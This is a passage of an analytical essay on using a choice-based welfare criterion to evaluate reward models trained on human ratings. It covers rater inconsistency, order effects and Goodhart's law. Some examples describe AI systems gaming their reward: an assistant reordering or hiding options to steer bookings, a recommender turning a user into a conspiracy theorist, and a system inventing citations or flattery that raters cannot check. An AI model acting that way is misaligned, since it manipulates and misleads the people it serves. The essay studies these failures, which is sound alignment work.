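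Sunstein also doubts that deferring to people's judgments about their ultimate aims would help regulators much, because most choices that regulators deal with concern means, such as cars, meals and medicines. He adds that the case for always deferring to judgments about ultimate aims rests on contested philosophical commitments. If someone risks an early death for very little in return, Sunstein thinks a regulator may conclude that the choice was bad for that person even if nobody can identify a factual error.

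Sunstein's view therefore conflicts directly with P*. Suppose a healthy man in his thirties fully understands the risks of a pandemic and never wears a mask. Leaving aside the danger to others, going without a mask ranks above wearing one for him under P*. Sunstein would let evidence about the man's welfare count, but under P* no such evidence can reverse the ranking once his choices are in the domain.

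To do so, a regulator needs a standard of welfare that doesn't come from the man's choices. Sunstein finds fault with each of the main candidates. He thinks pleasure leaves out things people legitimately care about, preferences can reflect bias, and lists of objective goods tend to overlook how much people differ. He offers the presumption as something supporters of all three could accept, and he urges regulators to be cautious in overriding informed choices. His approach is easiest to apply where all three standards agree, as they might about a pointless early death. Where they disagree, a regulator who overrides an informed choice must choose one.

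## How reward learning could use the criterion

Much like Bernheim's policy adviser, developers who fit a reward model want to know which of two options would be better for someone, and their evidence is a record of choices that may conflict. With the usual Bradley-Terry fit, they can always compare the two options, but P* sometimes leaves them unranked, which makes it harder to build into a training procedure.

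### Responses, conditions and suspect comparisons

To apply P*, developers have to describe each comparison as a generalized choice situation. The constraint set contains the candidate responses to a prompt. The ancillary condition covers whatever can change while the responses stay the same, such as their order, the wording of the instructions, the rating page's layout and how long the rater has been working.

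Each option a rater judges should include the prompt as well as the response. "Yes, with food" may be a good answer to one question about medicines and a dangerous answer to another, so a rater who accepts it for the first and rejects it for the second has not reversed her choice.

The delegation test helps classify most other features. A user normally receives one response and never sees the rating page, so a response's position on that page is ancillary. Bullet points inside a response reach the user, so they are part of the option. A rater's fatigue at the end of a shift is ancillary, but a user's fatigue may be a welfare-relevant state, because a short answer might serve her better when she is tired.

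A comparison is suspect if the rater misunderstood the responses or had no way to check them. Suppose a rater must choose between two computer programs, D and E. She wants the one that works but can't tell which it is, and she picks D. If the developers then run both programs and show her that D crashes, and she switches to E, they have grounds to drop her first choice and keep the second. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly note that people who rate the safety of requests about nuclear reactors or software exploits may lack the expertise to judge how dangerous an answer would be, and suggest comparing their ratings with expert reviews.

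The criterion carries over least well to reward learning because raters usually choose for someone else. Norma orders her own lunch, whereas a rater usually compares answers to a stranger's question. Bernheim defers to Norma partly because she alone knows how her experiences feel, and a rater has no such knowledge of the user. Raters may also have other aims. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. P* computed from raters' choices therefore ranks responses by what raters would pick for other people. A user's choice between two answers to her own question is better evidence of what is good for her.

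### When the display decides the ranking

Suppose raters compare two responses, B and C, shown one above the other, and position strongly affects their choices.

| | B shown first | B shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choosing B | 80% | 30% |
| Raters choosing C | 20% | 70% |

If B comes first in 70% of trials, its overall share is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%. If B comes first in 30% of trials, its share is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%, or 45%, and C's is 55%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data puts B 0.62 points above C in the first case and 0.20 points below it in the second. The responses and raters are the same in both cases, so the mix of displays alone determines which response the system learns to favour, whereas P* leaves B and C unranked whatever the mix.

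Developers can remove the dependence on the mix by showing each order half the time, which gives B 55%. They can also add a position term p to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing B = r(B) − r(C) + p when B is first

log-odds of choosing B = r(B) − r(C) − p when B is second

The figures in the table give a position bonus of about 1.12 and put B 0.27 points ahead. B would then win about 57% of the time if position had no effect.

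This is a serious objection to leaving the pair unranked. Nobody thinks a response becomes better by appearing first, and the two orders are mirror images, so weighting them equally seems fair. But developers can't derive equal weights from raters' choices, and the simple position term assumes that appearing first gives the same bonus in every pair. Most other conditions have no mirror image. If raters favour a response early in a shift but reject it late in the shift, an equal mix of early and late ratings is no more neutral than any other mix.

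The percentages also don't show which raters are inconsistent. Suppose moving a response to the top never makes a rater stop choosing it. Then, by Goldin and Reck's reasoning, 30% of raters choose B in either position, 20% choose C in either position, and the other 50% choose whichever comes first. P* ranks B above C for the first group and C above B for the second, and it gives no ranking for the third. Part of the conflict is disagreement between people, so a system that could identify a user's group could give a definite answer to users in the first two.

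### A reward model for each condition

Under Theorem 3, P* amounts to unanimity among utility functions, one for each ancillary condition. That suggests a procedure:

1. List the conditions under which raters' choices should count.
2. Collect comparisons of the same responses under each condition, assigning raters to conditions at random.
3. Remove comparisons that raters demonstrably misunderstood.
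4. Fit a separate reward model to the choices made under each condition.
5. Replace the current response only if the new one scores higher in every model.

Here is an invented example with two conditions. Each figure is the new answer's score minus the current answer's score.

| Change to the current answer | Start of shift | End of shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an arithmetic slip | +1.2 | +0.5 | Accept |
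| Add three paragraphs of background | +0.6 | −0.4 | Unranked |
| Replace the summary with a joke | −0.8 | −0.3 | Reject |

A single model fitted to an even mix of the data would roughly average the two columns. It would add the background, at about +0.1, although tired raters prefer the answer without it.

The order of responses on the page needs separate treatment because, although a rater can make every comparison at the end of a shift, each comparison has one response first and the other second. A model that scores one response at a time can't represent the effect of this order. Developers could instead fit a model that predicts the rater's choice from both responses and their positions, run it twice with the positions swapped, and accept a ranking only if the same response wins both times.

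*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a similar rule for people whose preferences change over time, perhaps because an AI system influenced them. It assigns a separate reward function to each cognitive state θ that a person could be in. A policy, meaning a rule for how the system behaves, is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

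where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to the function for state θ. This allows a system to influence people, as a tutor or a therapy chatbot should, provided that no state's reward function scores the result below what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Both rules depend on which reward functions are included, and fitting the models doesn't determine that. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) argues that claims about welfare always need a further normative step, and that the internal reward signals of artificial agents therefore cannot serve as a welfare criterion. In the procedure above, developers take that step when they list the conditions and decide which comparisons to remove.

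Collecting the data need not be very expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing raters 5% of their items a second time would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Giving different raters different wordings of the same item requires no extra ratings, though the alternatives must be written with care. But that design compares groups of people, so it cannot show whether any one person reversed her choice.

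AI judges, which Ghafouri and colleagues say are increasingly replacing human raters, make it even cheaper to repeat comparisons. These judges have documented biases towards certain positions and towards long answers, and developers can test for position bias by running each comparison in both orders. Agreement across the orders shows only that the judge is consistent. It is evidence about people's welfare only if the judge's choices match those of people who understood the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that developers often validate judges against human ratings that were unstable.

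They also consider the possibility that human preference data will matter less as developers rely more on rewards a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. They reply that preference data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. In these areas the answer often depends on what people value, so choice reversals are likely to be a problem.

### Acting when the models disagree

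An economist can report that a comparison is undecided, but a chatbot has to reply somehow.

The procedure keeps the current response by default. This is cautious, but it favors whatever came first. If the current system writes long answers because an earlier group of raters liked them, it will keep writing them until the models for every condition agree on something shorter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges a similar problem, that inaction may be the only policy that satisfies its rule if the reward functions disagree enough.

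A more permissive rule would allow any change that is no worse under at least one condition, but a series of such changes can leave people worse off. Suppose the current answer scores 5 under each of two conditions, a second answer scores 7 and 3, and a third scores 4 and 4. The permissive rule allows a move from the first answer to the second and then from the second to the third, because each move is an improvement under one condition. But the third answer is worse than the first under both conditions. Requiring each change to be an improvement under every condition prevents this.

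The system could also ask the user what she wants, for example a short answer or a detailed one. She chooses for herself, so developers don't need to rely on a rater's guess about what suits her. But the question is a new choice situation with its own wording, and answering it takes effort.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a similar trade-off mathematically, comparing building preferences into a prediction system during training with training it to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards. Under certain conditions, applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision the predictions might serve, because training towards one set of preferences can destroy information that other users need. He extends the argument to language models, where committing to one fixed weighting of objectives gives up useful flexibility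 if the objectives are uncertain. This supports leaving disputed comparisons open until a user is present. But the result can reverse when the richer information is hard for people to use. For example, a user might reasonably prefer that developers guess rather than have to answer three questions before every reply.

Offering users both responses brings back the order effect. If users behave like the raters in the example, 80% will take B when it is on top and 30% when it is underneath. Randomizing the order keeps the system from favouring either response, but half the users still take whichever is on top. If developers add these choices to the training data without recording the order, the next reward model will also depend on how often each response was shown on top.

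During training there is a further difficulty, because standard methods adjust a system to raise a single number, and P* supplies only a partial ranking. One substitute is the worst case:

score of y = the smallest value of r_d(y) − r_d(x) across all conditions d

where x is the current response and r_d is the reward model for condition d. The score is positive exactly when y beats x in every model. For the three changes in the table, it is +0.5, −0.4 and −0.8.

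This goes beyond P* in two ways. The extra background counts as worse than the current answer, whereas P* leaves the two unranked. The formula also compares the sizes of score differences across conditions, which unanimity never requires. Tired raters may choose more randomly, which would shrink every score difference in their model. The end-of-shift model would then tend to set the score for any change that both models favour, even if tired raters cared about that change just as much.

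### Cycles, slips and untested conditions

P* is guaranteed to have no cycles only if raters sometimes choose from larger sets, but developers commonly collect choices between pairs. Suppose 70% of raters choose a concise answer over a thorough one, 70% choose the thorough one over a friendly one, and 70% choose the friendly one over the concise one. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

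Numerical scores can't form a cycle, so the per-condition procedure avoids cycles by imposing an order on choices that may not have one. Showing some raters all three answers at once, like the full menu in the earlier diner example, would be more informative.

A harder problem is that P* requires a person never to choose the lower-ranked option, but raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater always thinks x is better than y but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. The chance of no mistakes in 20 trials is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so P* would usually fail to rank x above y. The opposite error is also possible, since a rater who really does choose y 20% of the time may never choose it in a few trials.

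| Number of trials | No slips from a rater who always favours x | No choices of y from a rater who picks it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost never |

With little data, P* ranks pairs it should leave open. With a lot of data, it ranks almost nothing, because every rater eventually slips.

A tolerance threshold fixes this. Suppose developers rank x above y if a rater chooses y at most twice in 20 trials. The steady rater then meets the threshold 92% of the time, but a rater whose underlying rate of choosing y is 20% also meets it about one time in five.

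The threshold also changes the criterion so that it overrules some choices. That seems harmless in many cases, but if only one rater in twenty notices that a response contains a wrong dose, the threshold discards the only informed choice. Developers would need to show that she was right and exclude the other raters' choices as suspect, which they can do only if they know the dose is wrong.

Larger sets still give some protection against cycles. Suppose x ranks above y when raters choose y at most a share t of the time from any set that also contains x. If n responses formed a cycle, raters choosing from all n would pick each one at most a share t of the time. The shares must add up to 1, so n × t would have to be at least 1. With a tolerance t of 10%, a cycle must therefore contain at least ten responses, provided that raters have also chosen from the larger sets.

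The per-condition procedure resembles P* but is much more tolerant of conflicting choices. With enough data on a pair, a fitted score favours whichever response raters choose more than half the time, so nearly half the choices under each condition can be for the other response. The procedure effectively treats conflict within a condition as noise or disagreement between people, and leaves a pair unranked only when the conditions conflict. Developers can bring it closer to P* by requiring a larger margin. For example, if one response leads by at least 2.2 points under every condition, the predicted chance that a rater chooses the other is no more than about 10%.

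Developers also can't test every condition. Six features with two settings each, such as two layouts and two wordings, combine into 64 conditions. Testing one pair of responses 20 times under each would take 1,280 comparisons. A developer who tests one layout with fresh raters will find more apparent agreement than one who tests more conditions, so anyone who wants decisive results has a reason to test fewer. Developers who publish rankings of this kind should say which conditions they tested.

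### How stable raters' judgments are

Ghafouri and colleagues provide some evidence on how often raters contradict themselves. They argue that many of the ratings used to train AI systems may not reflect preferences at all. Their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (most harmful).

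Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 36% of the pairs in PluriHarms and 20% in PRISM were inconsistent. In a robustness check, they applied the same cut-offs to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent, so the true rate in PRISM is quite uncertain.

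The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt arguably deserves a higher score, for example because it asks for more graphic cruelty. In the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent, 71% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Even so, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. In PRISM, someone rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

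Averages can hide these reversals. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software had average harm ratings of 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters found one wording more alarming, and some the other. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. Training a separate reward model for each wording would probably reveal the difference in the reactor case but not the reversals in the software case. Developers need repeated ratings from the same people to find those reversals.

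Ghafouri and colleagues also measure each rater's consistency across a whole theme, such as privacy or self-harm. The inconsistency ratio is

variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected from random groups of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means a rater's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Raters below the median ratio rated harm 13 points higher on average than those above it. If inconsistency were random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages.

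To see how this affects training labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view on whether its harm was above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, however, the verdict changes for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of raters count, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half count. These total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons.

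Even 11% would be a substantial effect, but the effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which verdicts are easy to flip. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall at the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale.

The inconsistency ratio may also penalize careful raters. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful, so prompts on the same theme can differ widely. A rater who scores a mild request about theft 10 and a serious one 90 has high variance within that theme, while a rater who scores both 90 has none. This might partly explain why the raters with low ratios seemed stricter.

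### Discarding unstable ratings or leaving the verdict open

Ghafouri and colleagues keep the idea of a genuine preference, which they expect to be stable over time and across changes of wording, to predict behaviour, and to fit with a person's other attitudes. They distinguish it from constructed preferences, non-attitudes (answers from people who have no view), and measurement artifacts (answers that result from a failure of the rating process, such as a rater not reading the reply).

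In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same reply. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They acknowledge that these labels are interpretations based on the content, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look the same.

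They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, treating constructed preferences with caution, and repairing the rating process if it produces artifacts. An artifact is a suspect choice in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. One rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which suggests that she hadn't read it the first time. But instability alone doesn't show a misunderstanding. An analyst using P* would keep unstable judgments as evidence that two options should stay unranked, instead of excluding them or giving them less weight.

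The two approaches have much the same effect for a single greeting, since neither leads to a conclusion about how good the reply was. They differ more when developers remove a whole rater, which discards her clear judgments along with her unstable ones and, in PluriHarms, shifts the averages towards the stricter raters. If reasonable people construct their judgments about borderline requests, nothing in the data shows that the stricter answer is right. But a safety filter has to allow or block each request, so if developers use P*, they must justify a default for the cases it leaves open.

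Ghafouri and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests. They accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. They also say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve the reward models.

### Training raters to fit a model

Developers can also try to change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

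To learn the scoring from these comparisons, an algorithm must assume what people compare. One model assumes they compare partial return, the points collected along each path. Another assumes they compare regret, the points each path gives up relative to the best possible play. Suppose one path collects three coins in three moves while heading away from the goal, and the other makes three moves straight towards it. Someone comparing partial return would prefer the coin path, which scores 0 against −3 for the direct path. Someone comparing regret would prefer the direct path, because the coin path ends six squares further from the goal and will finish 3 points behind.

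In the first experiment, the researchers showed each path's partial return to one group and its regret to another, with about 40 people in each. Nobody told the participants to use these figures, but their choices fitted the matching model significantly better than a control group's choices did.

The researchers then taught smaller groups, of ten people each, to calculate either regret or partial return and choose by it. Each group's choices again moved towards the model it had learned. After regret training, an agent following the learned rewards also played near-optimally more often, but partial-return training did not have this effect. When participants had to apply their training to a new spaceship game, only the partial-return group's choices still fitted its model better than the control group's did. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game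 was too tiring. Changing just the wording of the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that each person has a hidden reward function and that these interventions change only how she expresses it. This assumption is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring. It is much less clearly reasonable when someone compares two replies to a grieving user, because the person comparing them may have no settled scoring to express.

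Showing a figure, teaching a rule or rewording the question leaves the paths unchanged, so each is an ancillary condition under P*. Whether choices made without training should still count depends on what the training taught. If it helped raters see that collecting the coins leaves the vehicle further from its goal, developers have some reason to exclude the choices raters made before they understood this. If it only told raters which quantity to compare, both sets of choices count, and the pairs on which they conflict stay unranked.

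The distinction will matter more if developers start training language models on comparisons of whole conversations. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most such training now treats each reply as a single decision, and the different preference models largely coincide in that case. In a whole conversation, partial return might favour a tutor who gives the answer at once, while regret might favour one who asks a question first. Developers who taught every rater to choose by the same rule would see few reversals, so they would need an untrained control group to see which rankings depend on the training.

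## What it means for a learned reward to diverge from the criterion

Because a reward model ranks every pair of responses and P* ranks only some, the two can differ in several ways, some more serious than others. Bernheim and Rangel wrote about economic policy, so classifying these differences requires extending their definitions to reward models.

### Contradicted, unsupported and disputed rankings

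The clearest failure is a reward that ranks y above x although x P* y. In an invented example, developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the diner's choices between pairs of dishes. She has taken pasta over soup ten times, soup over fish ten times, and fish over pasta once. The best-fitting scores put pasta 2.2 points above soup and soup 2.2 points above fish, so the model predicts that she would choose pasta over fish about 99% of the time. But she has never taken pasta over fish, and she takes fish when all three dishes are on the menu, so P* ranks fish above pasta.

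The model is wrong by the standard of the diner's own choices. Developers can see this without knowing what she truly prefers, or whether she has a true preference at all. They could also have avoided the error, because any finite set of options can be given scores that agree with every ranking in P*. To find such scores, they give the highest score to an option that P* ranks no other option above, then repeat with the remaining options, giving a lower score each time. There is always such an option because P* has no cycles. For the diner, this method puts fish first, pasta second and soup third.

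A reward can also rank two options that P* leaves unranked. The fitted model puts soup above fish, but the diner takes soup from the two-dish menu and fish from the full one, so her choices neither support nor rule out the model's ranking. Ranking such a pair can still force the model to contradict P* on another pair. P* ranks pasta above soup, so a model that respects this and puts soup above fish must also put pasta above fish, but P* ranks fish above pasta.

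Finally, a reward may rely on choices that the criterion excludes. Say a rater compares a confident answer about a drug's side effects with a more cautious one. She picks the confident answer eight times in ten when she can't check the facts, but always picks the cautious one when she can see the drug's leaflet. A reward model fitted only to her unchecked choices puts the confident answer 1.4 points ahead. If developers exclude those choices as suspect, P* ranks the cautious answer higher and the reward contradicts it. If they count all her choices, P* ranks neither answer above the other, and the reward's ranking is merely unsupported. Whether to exclude the unchecked choices depends on whether she understood the answers, which her choices alone can't establish.

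Developers can narrow such disputes by first comparing the reward with P* computed from all choices. Excluding choices never removes a ranking from P*, so a reward that contradicts P* when all choices are included will still contradict it after any exclusion that leaves some choices in which both options were available.

### Goodhart's law with an incomplete target

Discussions of Goodhart's law usually compare a proxy's score with the true value of its target. P* doesn't assign each response a true value, so there is no single gap to measure. But developers can still count the pairs on which a learned reward contradicts P*, and they can sometimes bound the losses. This restatement is an inference from P*, not a result that Bernheim and Rangel prove.

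It preserves the main lesson of the law. Suppose one response in a thousand contains flattery so heavy that people reject it in every setting, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary response. The model gets all other settled pairs right. Only about one random pair in 500 contains exactly one of these flattering responses, so the model looks excellent in a test on random pairs. But if a system generates several responses and gives the user the one with the highest score, the user will get a heavily flattering response whenever the system generates one.

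| Responses generated | Chance that the user gets one that people always reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but the system searches harder for high scores, and the highest scores go to responses the reward model misjudges. Developers should therefore count contradictions among the responses the trained system gives, as well as among ordinary ones.

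To estimate losses, they can use CV-A and CV-B. Suppose an update changes the replies that 240 people receive. For 40 of them, P* ranks the new reply below the old one, and their choices imply that each has lost between 30 and 50 cents. For the other 200, P* does not rank the two replies, and each person may have gained up to 10 cents or lost up to 20. The total effect lies between a gain of $8 and a loss of $60. The 40 contradictions account for $12 to $20 of losses, so most of the uncertainty comes from the unranked pairs.

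This calculation requires evidence of what people would give up for a better reply. Ordinary preference data don't contain that evidence, because a reward model's score differences reflect how reliably raters pick one reply over another. For example, a rater may always prefer a reply without a spelling mistake but care very little about spelling.

### Responses nobody has compared

A strongly optimized system will also produce responses unlike any that people have judged. P* gives no usable ranking of two responses that have never been available together, so developers have to treat their ranking as unknown.

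Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst fill gaps in choice data with predictions from a reliable model of behaviour. But if developers use the reward model to predict what people would choose, and then check it against those predictions, it will pass automatically. They need to check it against new human comparisons instead, and to collect more each time training changes what the system produces.

Strong optimization also makes behaviour uniform on open pairs, even when one response has only a small lead. In the earlier example, response B was only slightly ahead of C after developers corrected for position, but a system that simply maximizes the score would give everyone B.

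### Steering how people choose

An AI system that deals with people directly can also change the conditions in which they choose. Suppose a travel assistant offers a user two hotels, the Park and the Quay, and she books whichever it lists first. If the assistant earns more reward when she books the Park, it can learn to list the Park first.

Both hotels are available in either order, so only the ancillary condition has changed, and P* does not determine whether she is better or worse off. The same is true if the assistant raises the Park's share of bookings from 10% to 90%. P* alone therefore gives no grounds for condemning a system that only steers the frame in which people choose, or for praising one that puts fruit before cake. Both conclusions follow directly from Bernheim and Rangel's result about changes in the setting alone.

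Steering can also distort the evidence. If the assistant always puts the Park first, the record will soon contain only bookings made in that order, and the user will have chosen the Park every time. An analyst who looks only at this record will conclude that P* ranks the Park above the Quay, but only because the assistant no longer shows the options in the order in which the user chose the Quay. To compute P* correctly, developers would have to keep testing displays that the assistant has stopped using.

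One way to condemn steering is to exclude some of the choices it produces. Bernheim and Rangel mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but their test covers only confusion. Suppose the assistant hides that the Quay offers free cancellation, and the user chooses the Park. Her choice is then suspect. If she always books the Quay when she knows the terms, P* ranks the Quay higher, and the assistant has made her worse off.

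If she knows all about both hotels and still follows the order of the list, she hasn't misunderstood anything. A critic who calls this manipulation needs to explain what is wrong with exploiting her habit. Perhaps the assistant's operator owes her a neutral display, or perhaps nobody should use her habits for their own ends without telling her. Both reasons are plausible, but they come from ideas about fairness and autonomy, not from P*.

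### Systems that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers deeper forms of influence. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Each step the system takes scores differently under his original outlook than under the one he would acquire.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
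|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Changed | −100 | 100 |

Suppose developers train the system to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 in the first step, while he still objects, and 100 in each of the next two, after he has changed, for a total of 100. The system therefore does best by converting him. The paper argues that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have an objective much like this one.

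Scoring everything by the outlook Bob starts with protects him if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist. But if he already is, the system will work to keep him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. Retraining may not help either, because he will keep asking for more of the same.

The paper's rule of unambiguous desirability requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every outlook the system could bring about. Three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 under Bob's original outlook, against 30 for inaction, so the rule forbids them. Under his changed outlook, they score 300, against −300 for inaction. If these scores describe what he would choose in each state, and both states count, P* does not rank the two policies. Bob's protection therefore comes from the rule's default, under which the system does nothing when his outlooks disagree.

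The same default blocks influence that many people would welcome. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. The paper concludes that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. An analyst using P* has the same difficulty and needs a reason from outside the choices to trust one of Diana's outlooks over the other.

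The rule also gives a veto to outlooks that a person never adopts. Suppose a system could persuade someone that all medicine is poison but never would. That possible outlook would still count against giving her sound medical advice. A more persuasive system can bring about more outlooks, so it may face more vetoes. Inaction is also hard to define, because an assistant that lists hotels has to put one of them first.

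Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting a system's influence instead of requiring every outlook to agree. They object that inaction always satisfies the stricter version of the unanimity rule, and they expect that this version would often recommend inaction in practice. But inaction can fail, because the stricter version also rejects a policy if another acceptable policy is at least as good under every outlook and better under at least one. For example, it rejects inaction if a tutor's help is better under every outlook. Their worry about caution still applies to cases like Diana's, where inaction is the only policy that passes.

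Kanwal and Tran's model separates what a system does from how it presents information and frames options, much as Bernheim and Rangel separate options from ancillary conditions. One of its constraints limits how far the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a reference policy:

gap₀ + gap₁ + … + gap_T ≤ B, and gapₜ ≤ δ at every time t

gapₜ is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the two policies at time t, B is the total influence allowed, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Suppose a viewer would choose long films 60% of the time under the reference policy, but chooses them 58%, 52% and 45% of the time in three successive months with a new recommender. The gaps are 2, 8 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 25. If B is 20, the recommender exceeds the limit on total influence, even though nobody has shown that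 the viewer is worse off.

Another constraint forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's reason for excluding misinformed choices, and it would apply to the assistant that hides the Quay's cancellation terms.

The assistant that only reorders the hotels might pass both tests. The user has no false beliefs, and researchers who always showed her the hotels in the same order might find that her preferences hadn't changed. Anyone who objects to the assistant would need a rule that addresses framing directly.

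Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints express normative choices, and they leave the limits and the reference policy for others to set. In education, for example, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. They also keep "true experienced well-being" as the system's ultimate goal, although they think people construct preferences through interaction. Their approach therefore limits influence, which P* does not, but it relies on the kind of hidden target that P* avoids.

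### P* as a proxy or as the standard

How much a contradiction matters depends on why choices count. They may count because they reveal true preferences or, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

If people have true preferences, P* is itself a proxy, and a system can over-optimize it. Suppose raters never check citations, and a system learns to invent convincing ones. Raters pick the answer with invented citations whatever the layout, order or time of day, so P* ranks it above an honest answer, and so does a reward model trained on these choices. Developers would find no contradictions, because every rater makes the same mistake. As with the diner who never notices a dish, repeating the comparison would not reveal the problem.

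Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related error that consistency checks can't detect. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant something else, may give perfectly stable ratings that measure the wrong thing. On this reading, a contradiction between the reward and P* is evidence, but not proof, that the reward is wrong, since a reward that gave lower scores for invented citations would contradict P* and still be correct.

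The remaining gap between P* and a person's true preferences would be very hard to measure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses two ways to recover what it calls a true reward function. Developers could infer it from a person's biased answers, but they would need a correct model of all her biases. Or they could put her in a position to answer without bias, which might require her to know everything relevant. The paper describes both as unrealistic and questions whether a true reward function exists.

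If there are no true preferences, P* may serve as the standard, and a reward diverges from it when it fails to match settled choices. The invented citations are still a problem, because the raters misunderstood what they were choosing and their choices should not count, even if nobody has noticed the mistake. The standard would then be P* computed only from choices the raters understood, which developers can only approximate by removing the misunderstood choices they detect. Their result is therefore a proxy on either reading, but on this one it approximates a set of informed choices rather than a hidden ranking.

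The two readings differ most over open pairs. If raters choose a long answer in the morning and a short one in the evening, someone who believes in true preferences can say that one answer is better for them and more research might show which. Someone who doesn't may conclude there is nothing to discover, in which case developers would need a fair way to decide, such as asking each user. For length and tone, the evidence that people construct their preferences makes it hard to assume a hidden right answer. The distinction hardly matters for a program that crashes or a citation that doesn't exist, because raters who learned the facts would probably change their minds.

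### Values that choices don't show

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices are too narrow a basis for judging AI systems on either reading, because a preference ranking mixes a person's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations.

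They add that methods for correcting preferences rely on judgments from outside the preferences, such as which conditions count as "ancillary". They describe ancillary conditions as a reason to exclude choices, but Bernheim and Rangel use the term differently. The criticism still applies to P*, both when an analyst separates options from conditions and when she excludes suspect choices.

The objection is strongest when a person's choices are consistent. Suppose a woman scrolls through videos every evening instead of calling her sister. She does this in every setting and knows what she is giving up, so P* ranks scrolling above calling. A reward that ranks the call higher contradicts P*, but it may better match what she cares about. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, an analyst could exclude her choices only with evidence that she misunderstands her options, for example that the app makes her overestimate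 how much she will enjoy the next video.

Edelman and colleagues also object that a ranking doesn't include reasons. A person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, but a list of her choices shows only that she picked the honest option. Knowing her reason could help a system judge a response that nobody has compared with others, such as a new kind of misleading advertisement. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record in a more structured way what people value, including how their values support one another. They describe these models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

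The criticism applies to much alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review shows how common this substitution is, but it does not show that systems trained on some other account of values would treat people better.

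Developers can accept that values are more than choices and still count the cases where a learned reward contradicts P*. A reward that overrides an informed choice may be justified, but developers should be able to say which value it serves and how they know the person holds it. Otherwise they can't tell whether a reward reflects the woman's wish to be closer to her sister or ranks her options wrongly, as the model that gave the diner pasta did.
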